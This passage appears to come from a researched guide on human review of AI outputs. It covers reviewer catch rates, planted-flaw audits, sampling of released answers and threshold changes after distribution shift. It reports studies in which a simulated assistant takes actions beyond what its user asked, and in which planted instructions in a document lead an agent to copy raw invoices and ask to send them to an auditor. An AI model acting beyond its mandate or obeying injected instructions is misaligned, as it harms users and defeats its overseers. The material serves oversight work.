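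The trial shows that radiologists can find more cancers with fewer readings, but not that a higher share of cancers among the exams they read was the reason. The AI's marks on the images may have produced much of the gain by pointing radiologists to small tumours. False alarms hardly changed. That would fit a bias that worked in opposite directions for low-risk and high-risk exams, but better information from the marks could also explain it. Radiologists also didn't follow the AI blindly. They were instructed to recall women in the riskiest 1% or so of exams unless the AI was obviously wrong, and they recalled 38.9% of them.

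A person read every exam in the trial, so there was no low-risk tier and the triage miss rate was zero. The trial therefore can't show how many cancers a hospital would miss if it left the lowest-scoring exams unread.

### When the remaining flaws are harder

An earlier filter can leave reviewers with the hardest flaws to see. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people checked matches that commercial face-recognition systems had wrongly accepted. Stricter settings produced fewer wrong matches, but the ones that remained were harder to spot. At the strictest setting, where the system wrongly matches one pair of different people in 100,000, reviewers caught wrong matches at less than half the rate they did at looser settings. Reviewers also did better with some systems than with others that had similar error rates, so a company can't infer its reviewers' catch rate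 from the accuracy of its score.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions in a day. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed all 18 actions and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. For another group, a model first cleared eight harmless actions, which raised the share of unrequested actions from 39% to 70%, and this group blocked 53.9% of them. Yan did not test this difference, which could be chance with groups of 34 and 44 people, but there is no sign in the data that filtering helped reviewers catch more. Unrequested actions were common with or without the filter, so the study is weak evidence about rare flaws.

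### Measuring the catch rate with planted flaws

The company can't calculate its catch rate from its approval rate, because it doesn't know how many of the approved answers were flawed. It can instead plant flawed answers and count how many its staff stop, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms:

1. Collect answers with confirmed flaws, in roughly the mix of types and difficulty found in the review tier. Add some that careful reviewers have confirmed to be sound.
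2. Put them into the normal queue, unmarked and a few at a time, at different points in the working day.
3. Make sure that the system holds them back from customers whatever the reviewer decides.
4. Divide the planted flaws that staff stopped by all planted flaws. The sound answers that staff stopped give the rate of wrongful stops.

Evans and colleagues gave their planted exams invented names and identity numbers, blocked them from any official report, and told radiologists about a planted exam only when they tried to file an abnormal finding. No radiologist reported recognising one. The researchers suggest that hospitals could use the method for routine audits.

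If the company plants 50 flawed answers over four weeks, the share of flawed answers in the review tier rises only from 4.75% to about 5%, too little to change how staff read. If staff stop 40 of the 50, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 90%. If they stop 160 of 200, the interval narrows to 74% to 85%. To show with 95% confidence that staff catch at least 90% of flawed answers, the company needs to plant at least 29, and staff must catch all of them. Judging each reviewer separately would take at least 29 planted answers per reviewer.

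Planted flaws that are easy to spot make reviewers look better than they are. The company should plant flaws that its assistant has produced, including some that staff approved by mistake. It should also compare reviewers' results on flaws planted early and late in a shift, since Anthropic's early and late rates differed by a factor of three.

Planted test cases are better for measuring the catch rate than for raising it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen. Telling reviewers after every answer whether they were right could lower the catch rate. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, people who got such feedback became even more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because it mostly confirmed that there was nothing to find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search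 performance* describes an earlier attempt to improve detection by several methods. Only adding short bursts of trials with many targets and with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms.

### Review, block or redesign

At a low catch rate, blocking an output can be cheaper than asking someone to read it. In the terms of the break-even formula, blocking is cheaper than review when the risk *p* is above

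(*S* − *c* − *f* × *S*) / ((1 − *h*) × *L* + *S* − *f* × *S*)

Together with the break-even risk for review, and with the company's figures as before (*c* = $2, *L* = $400, *S* = $20, *f* = 2%), this gives the cheapest choice at each level of risk:

| Reviewer catch rate | Release if risk is below | Review if risk is between | Block if risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.75% | 0.75% and 18% | 18% |
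| 50% | 1.2% | 1.2% and 8% | 8% |
| 13.6% | 4.4% | 4.4% and 4.8% | 4.8% |

At a catch rate of 13.6%, almost no answer is worth reviewing, and below 12.5% none is. A company with a miss-rate cap can block more answers, but it can't release more, even though the table would allow it. If the company blocks the 150 answers that score above 90, of which 90 are flawed, the number of flawed answers reaching customers falls from 48 to 30 at a catch rate of 80%, and from 174 to 96 at 13.6%. These counts assume that staff catch the same share of the remaining flaws. The face-recognition results make that doubtful, so the company should measure the catch rate again after it starts blocking.

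Blocking suits coding agents because a blocked agent can often find another way to do the job. It works less well when a customer is waiting for a refund, so the company then has to improve the review itself.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, compared four designs for approval prompts. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and it later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe:

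| Prompt shows | Unsafe requests caught | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's limits and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts with a one-sentence statement of the consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

With a triage miss rate of 1%, going from the first design to the last would cut the total miss rate from 55% to 25%. Most of the gain came from adding information. The gain from the one-sentence statement was about eight percentage points, but this is uncertain, with an interval from 20 points better to 4 points worse. The statement made no difference for violations that depended on several linked steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 of those unsafe requests with each of the last two designs. Half the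 requests were unsafe and each session was short, so these catch rates are probably higher than staff would achieve on a long queue of mostly sound outputs.

A summary also leaves out any flaws that the system writing it misses. The software that Hossain and colleagues built to detect such violations found 89.2% of them in a separate test, and the reviewer gets no warning about those it misses. If the company's judge model wrote the summaries, staff would tend to miss the same flaws as the judge.

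Giving people more say over the rules did not help in Yan's study. A third group could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action before the day began. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% and 46% in the other two groups. The cause of the higher approval rate is uncertain, because Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment and its members saw only the actions their own rules sent them.

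A second reviewer can help if either one can stop an output. Majority voting can fail to reduce misses when flaws are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining more people's judgements usually reduced misses, but not in one test where 10% of the items were positive and individuals missed more than half of the positive items. If three people each miss 60% of flaws independently, a majority of them misses 65%.

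The Swedish trial used second readers only for the riskiest exams, and the company could do the same. The 2,000 answers that score 50 or more contain 170 of its 200 flawed answers. At a catch rate of 80%, the first reviewer lets 34 of those through. A second reviewer could read the roughly 1,830 answers the first approved. If the two reviewers' errors are independent, the second would stop about 27 of those 34, worth $10,900. The extra reading would cost about $3,700, and wrongly stopping sound answers would cost another $700.

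## Checking the low-risk tier after deployment

The company can't learn its miss rate from the 4,000 answers its staff read each week, because every miss is among the 6,000 that nobody reads. Two weeks could produce identical review tiers while the released answers contained no flaws in one week and 300 in the other. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that in general, even labeling every item in the review tier can't give a useful upper limit on the misses, so someone has to label a sample of the released items.

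### Elusion tests

Lawyers have faced this problem for years, because a party to a lawsuit may have to hand over every relevant document in a collection of millions. The party uses search terms or a learned model to decide which documents people will read. Lawyers call the rest the null set, and they check a random sample of it in an elusion test. *The Grossman-Cormack Glossary of Technology Assisted Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2013) defines elusion as the fraction of documents identified as non-relevant that are in fact relevant, which in triage terms is the false omission rate. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois uses this definition in its *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018).

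The case concerned the price of a drug for infants with seizures. The plaintiffs wanted a sample of the null set large enough for a 2% margin of error at 95% confidence, which takes at most about 2,400 documents. The drug maker objected that this would be expensive but gave no evidence. The court ordered the sample, reasoning that a keyword search will certainly miss some relevant documents and that sampling the null set shows how many.

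### No errors among 151 thyroid results

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and Evaluating an Autoverification RCV-Based System for Thyroid Function Profiles*, ran an elusion test, though they didn't call it that. Their hospital laboratory in Beijing releases thyroid results automatically unless a written rule holds them, for example because a value is outside set limits or has changed too much since the patient's last test. In a five-day trial, the rules passed 4,540 of 5,913 specimens. Two senior technologists checked a random sample of 151 of the passed specimens, about one in 30, and found no errors.

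If 2% of the passed results had been wrong, a sample of 151 would still have contained no errors about one time in 20. The trial's 95% upper confidence bound on the false omission rate is therefore about 2%, or about 89 errors among the 4,540.

That limit depends mainly on the sampling fraction. An organisation that checks one in *k* released outputs and finds no flaws can rule out more than about 3 × *k* misses, or 90 at one in 30, however many outputs it released. The laboratory passed 43,224 specimens in its first three months of regular use. Checking one in 30 of those would have taken about 1,440 checks, and a clean result would again have left room for about 90 errors, though the false omission rate would have been at most about 0.2%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that no valid method can do much better, because ruling out *m* misses among *N* released items takes on the order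 of *N* / *m* labels.

The miss rate also depends on how many of the 1,373 held specimens needed holding. The technologists checked one in ten and agreed with every hold. If all 1,373 were rightly held, 89 errors would mean a miss rate of 6.1%, so the trial can't quite confirm a 5% cap. It comes this close only because nearly a quarter of the specimens needed human review. If the company checked 151 of its 6,000 released answers and found no flaws, it could still have 118 misses among the 6,000, which would be a miss rate of 38%.

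### From a sample to a miss rate

The company can estimate its miss rate in three steps:

1. Misses = released answers × share of the sample that is flawed.
2. Flawed answers in the review tier = flawed answers that staff stopped ÷ reviewer catch rate.
3. Miss rate = misses ÷ (misses + flawed answers in the review tier).

If a team checks 600 of the 6,000 answers released in a week and finds one flaw, that suggests ten misses among all 6,000. In the review tier, staff stopped 152 flawed answers. Staff caught 80% of planted flaws, so the tier probably held about 190 flawed answers. The estimated miss rate is therefore 10 of 200 flawed answers, or 5%.

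One flaw is too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from less than one miss to about 55, so the miss rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 23%. If the company repeats the check for ten weeks and finds ten flaws in 6,000 answers, the interval for the miss rate narrows to 2.5% to 8.8%. The checks cost $1,200 a week, on top of $8,000 for ordinary review.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, shows this with a made-up example. Reviewers mark 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and leave 4 million unread. A sample suggests that 80,000 of the unread documents are relevant. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the search missed 80,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 24%. But samples from the other two groups show that only 225,000 of the documents marked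 relevant are, and that reviewers wrongly rejected 300,000 others. The whole process therefore missed 63% of the relevant documents, while the triage step alone missed 13%. By assuming that the reviewers made no mistakes, the first calculation understated the miss rate of the whole process and overstated that of the triage.

The sample sizes in that example come from an antitrust case about chicken prices. Gilbert (2018), in *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*, required 500 documents from each of the two reviewed groups and 2,000 from the unread group. An expert then reads all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. The company should also hide the group from its checkers, since a checker who knows the system has cleared an answer may expect it to be fine. Under the order, a process that finds 70% to 80% of the relevant documents is consistent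 with an adequate review, so a total miss rate of 20% to 30% can be acceptable in court.

### Leaning the sample towards the threshold

A uniform sample uses many checks on answers that are almost certainly sound. Of the company's ten misses, eight are among the 2,500 answers scoring 15 to 30, and two are among the 3,500 scoring below 15. The company can sample the higher band more heavily and correct for this by weighting each flaw it finds by one divided by the chance that the answer was checked.

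The estimate is most precise when about 380 of the 600 checks go to the higher band and 220 to the lower. Each flaw found in the higher band then counts as 2,500/380, or 6.6, misses, and each flaw found in the lower band counts as 15.9. This split is about as precise as 720 uniform checks, a useful but modest gain. With 500 checks in the higher band and 100 in the lower, each flaw found in the lower band would count as 35 misses, and the estimate would be less precise than one from 600 uniform checks.

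A more serious weakness of sampling by score alone is that the score may be systematically wrong. If the judge model gives very low scores to one kind of flawed answer, the audit will almost never check those answers. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (2026), which uses a stronger model to check some of a cheaper model's labels, therefore mixes score-based sampling with uniform sampling, so that every record has a minimum chance of selection. For the company, uniform sampling is also the most likely way to find a kind of flaw nobody has thought of.

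### Three kinds of distribution shift

A threshold that met the cap in the labelled week can fail later because the answers have changed. What the company should do depends on the kind of change:

- **Base-rate shift:** flaws become more or less common, but flawed answers still get the same range of scores as before, and so do sound ones.
- **Mix shift:** the proportions of different groups of answers change, while the rule works as well as before within each group.
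- **Flaw shift:** the flaws themselves change, for example because the company has replaced its AI model, and they get different scores.

Here is the threshold of 30 under an example of each:

| | Flawed answers | Misses | Miss rate | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original week | 200 | 10 | 5% | 0.17% |
| Base-rate shift: 6% of answers are flawed instead of 2% | 600 | 30 | 5% | 0.52% |
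| Mix shift: three times as many Spanish answers | 240 | 26 | 10.8% | about 0.4% |
| Flaw shift: a new model makes half as many errors, but subtler ones | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.25% |

If a base-rate shift triples the number of flawed answers, the rule still misses one in 20 of them. A cap on the miss rate therefore holds, while a cap on the false omission rate may not, but three times as many flawed answers reach customers whichever rate is capped. In the mix-shift example, the rule originally missed eight of 20 flawed Spanish answers and two of the 180 other flawed answers. With three times as many Spanish answers, it misses 24 of 60 flawed Spanish answers and still two of the other 180, so the overall miss rate rises from 5% to about 11%.

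Staff get good warning of a base-rate shift from the review tier, because at a catch rate of 80% they stop 456 flawed answers a week instead of 152. They get no warning of the flaw shift, because they see 85 flawed answers instead of 190 and reasonably conclude that the new model is better. Fewer flawed answers reach customers in total, about 32 a week instead of 48 if staff still catch 80%, but the rule's misses have risen from ten to 15 and it now breaks its 5% cap. Detecting this requires checking a sample of the new model's released answers, because the old set of known flawed answers contains only the old model's mistakes.

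### The SHIFT-JEV experiments

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well thresholds work after such changes. It used language models that pick one of several listed options, as the decision model Jev does, and decline to answer when a risk score is too high. The main experiments used two open-weight Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The cap was 10% error among answered cases (a false omission rate), and most thresholds came from Learn then Test at 90% confidence.

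The researchers then changed the test data in nine ways, including new subject matter, different proportions of the right answers, requests that none of the options covered and reworded options. With three training runs per model, this gave 27 tests for each:

| Score and threshold | Tests over the cap, small model | Cases answered | Tests over the cap, larger model | Cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
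| Highest option probability | 15 | 43% | 5 | 56% |
| Standard conformal sets | 14 | 54% | 9 | 74% |
| Learned risk score | 5 | 38% | 3 | 56% |
| Learned risk score, stricter of two thresholds | 3 | 35% | 2 | 52% |

The rule in the last row applies the stricter of two thresholds, one tested on ordinary data and the other on data from two different tasks. Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after looking at the results, so they present it as one that still needs to be confirmed. The tests also reuse the same cases across training runs, so the counts are descriptive. Still, the choice of score clearly mattered for the small model, even though the scores ranked errors about equally well. The researchers suggest that a single threshold on the highest probability doesn't carry over between tasks with very different numbers of options.

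With a 5% cap, the full SHIFT-JEV system had no violations on either model, but only because it answered almost nothing. In most runs, no threshold passed the test on the 400 available cases.

No threshold would have helped with some shifts. When the small model had to sort bank customers' messages into 77 categories, its accuracy was 18%, down from 73% on familiar tasks. Even after fine-tuning, 30% to 60% of its most confident answers on this task and one other were wrong.

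Saeed and colleagues also tested alarms on streams of 200 ordinary cases followed by 200 partly or wholly shifted ones. One alarm, called CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far each case departs from normal and goes off when the total gets too high. When every case after the change was shifted, it detected new subject matter or uncovered requests in 97% to 100% of streams, usually within about a dozen cases. But when only the proportions of the right answers changed, alarms based on confidence or on the input text detected the change in 0% to 1% of streams, because each case still looked normal. A test that compared how often the model chose each option with its earlier rates detected the change in 95% of these streams with the small model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 cases. It also gave false alarms in 6% and 10% of unshifted streams.

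The company could similarly track the share of answers that its rule flags. If the base rate rises from 2% to 6%, that share rises only from 40% to about 42%. This change would be visible over a week's 10,000 answers but hard to distinguish from random variation in a window of 50, the size that Saeed and colleagues used. They studied much larger shifts, in which some options became 10 or 100 times rarer than others. For the company, the number of flaws that staff stop is a better signal of the base rate.

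After an alarm, the system switched to a stricter threshold. On a set of exam questions, the share of streams over the cap fell from 98% to 44% with the small model, but only from 100% to 84% with the larger one. On requests that often had no suitable option, the share rose from 20% to 38% with the small model. A stricter threshold is therefore a reasonable first response, but it doesn't replace new labels.

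### Repairing the score and the threshold

**Recalibration by log-odds** corrects the stated risks. The odds of a flaw are *p* / (1 − *p*), and their logarithm is the log-odds. Platt scaling, which Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, recommends among other methods, fits two numbers to labelled cases:

new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*

The slope *a* corrects scores that are too extreme or not extreme enough, and *b* shifts all scores up or down. If only the base rate of flaws changes, *a* is 1 and *b* is the change in its log-odds. A rise in the base rate from 2% to 6% multiplies every answer's odds of a flaw by 3.1, so a risk of 0.5% becomes about 1.5%.

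Recalibration keeps the answers in the same order as long as *a* is positive, so it can't lower a miss rate that a flaw shift has raised. It does matter for a company that uses its break-even risk of 0.5% as the review threshold. Answers scoring 15 to 30 were flawed about once in 300, so they weren't worth reviewing. At a base rate of 6% they are flawed about once in 100, and the company should now review them. Roitman reports that as few as 50 labelled examples recover most of a model's calibration. That may work where errors are common, but 50 of the company's answers would contain about one flaw.

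**Reweighting** corrects for a mix shift. If Spanish answers have tripled, the company counts each flawed Spanish answer in its old labelled sample three times and sets the threshold again. This loses some precision because 20 flawed Spanish answers now stand in for 60. The sample's 200 flawed answers give about as much precision as 160 equally weighted ones. Reweighting fails if the new mix includes a group missing from the old sample.

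**Sequential tests** let the company check its audit results as often as it likes. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every week, would have about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The betting test that Kotte used to approve thresholds can also detect a rise in the false omission rate. The company starts with an imaginary dollar and bets that the rate has risen from 0.17% to 0.52%. Each flawed answer in the audit multiplies the money by 3.1, and each sound one multiplies it by 0.9965. The company raises an alarm if the money reaches $20. If the rate has not risen, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%. If it has risen to 0.52%, the money reaches $20 after about 1,250 checks on average, or about two weeks at 600 checks a week.

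**Online threshold updates** adjust the threshold after every flaw found. In the method of Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, people review everything on the risky side of the threshold and spot-check each remaining output with a fixed probability *γ*, before anyone acts on it. With a cap *α* and a step size *η*, and with scores that rise with risk, the updates are:

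- for each flaw found in the review tier, raise the threshold by *η* × *α*
- for each flaw found by a spot check, lower it by *η* × (1 − *γ* − *α*) / *γ*

The company might use a 5% cap, 10% spot checks and a step size of one point on its 100-point scale. Each flaw in the review tier then raises the threshold by 0.05 points, and each spot-checked flaw lowers it by 8.5. In a typical week, 190 flaws in the review tier raise it by 9.5 points and one spot-checked flaw lowers it by 8.5, so the changes nearly cancel out.

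Gibbs and colleagues prove that the gap between the actual miss rate and the cap is at most (1/*η* + 1/*γ*) divided by the expected number of flawed outputs. The proof assumes nothing about how the outputs change, so it holds even if the AI model is replaced. But it does assume that reviewers always recognise a flaw. With these settings (*η* is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1), the company would also need 11,000 flawed answers, more than a year's worth, to guarantee that it is within one percentage point of the cap. A larger step size shortens the wait but makes the threshold swing more widely. The guarantee applies to the miss rate over the whole period, so a month with too many misses followed by several over-cautious months would still satisfy it.

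### Updating written rules and learned scores

The thyroid laboratory updated its written rules after they went into regular use. Staff examined a sample of 381 held specimens and found that 36 (9.4%) had been held only because a value was outside the set limits. They widened the limits for three of the hormone measurements, and the share of specimens that passed rose from 75.2% to 77.8%.

Widening a limit can only move results from the review tier to the low-risk tier, so any harm would be among the results that now pass. The study's results include no sample of the specimens that passed after the change. Such a check would have taken little work, because the change released only about 460 more of the 17,812 specimens in the next three weeks. Since the rules are written down, the laboratory could have listed those specimens and checked every one.

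Retraining a learned score moves some outputs into the low-risk tier and others out of it, so the company would have to set a new threshold and check the answers that the old score held for review and the new one releases. Saeed and colleagues accepted an updated model only if it beat the old one on 80 new cases, with a p-value below 0.10, and lost no more than five percentage points on earlier tasks. This rule rejected every update in a control stage where nothing had changed. With the larger model, it also rejected a gain of 2.5 to 7.5 points on financial tweets, because 80 cases were too few to confirm a gain that small.

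The accepted updates still needed new thresholds, which the researchers set from 160 labelled cases for each new task. This worked well for one task, where the small model answered 44.5% of the cases and got 4.5% of those wrong. On the financial tweets, it answered about five of 400 cases and got two wrong. Its error rate on its original tasks was 11.6%, over the 10% cap.

A written rule doesn't need retraining, but it can become outdated without anyone noticing. The laboratory based its limits on past patients' results, and 97% of the patients in the study's data were adults, so the limits would be wrong for a children's hospital from the first day. Some written rules include a check for this. RADAR, for example, requires a source of code changes to have a clean record over the past 60 days.

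### When to suspend the low-risk tier

If people decide only after a bad result whether it is bad enough to stop automatic release, they will be under pressure to say that it isn't. Roitman describes a "probability contract" that settles the question in advance. It states how accurate the scores must be and for which kinds of inputs, how often someone will check, and what happens if a check fails, such as sending every decision to a slower, more careful system.

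The thyroid laboratory has a trigger of this kind. It regularly runs quality-control tests, and if the results become unstable and staff can't correct them, the system sends all patient results to manual review. The company can do something similar by running a fixed set of known flawed answers through its judge model every morning. If the scores change, someone has probably updated the model. Its full list might look like this:

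| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The company replaces the AI model or the judge model, or changes their instructions | Suspend before the change takes effect |
| The judge model's scores on the fixed set change | Suspend until staff know why |
| The betting test reaches $20 | Lower the threshold to 15 at once; suspend unless staff are also stopping about three times as many flaws |
| The audit finds a dangerous error | Suspend for that type of answer |
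| The share of flagged answers leaves its usual range | Lower the threshold and double the audit sample |
| The audit is late | Suspend |

The betting test has an exception for base-rate shifts because the miss rate still meets the cap when they occur. A change in the share of flagged answers isn't enough to justify suspension, since even the best alarm for such changes in the SHIFT-JEV experiments went off in 6% to 10% of normal streams. A late audit does justify suspension, because the company has no current evidence about misses until the audit is done.

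During a suspension, every output goes to human review until a new labelled sample supports a threshold. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) follows the same principle when it resets thresholds after a shift. If the new sample has too few labelled cases of a class, the procedure returns an infinite threshold for that class, which keeps the guarantee valid but is of no practical use until someone labels more cases. The company should likewise set its new threshold from the new sample alone, which needs at least 59 flawed answers for a 5% cap at 95% confidence.
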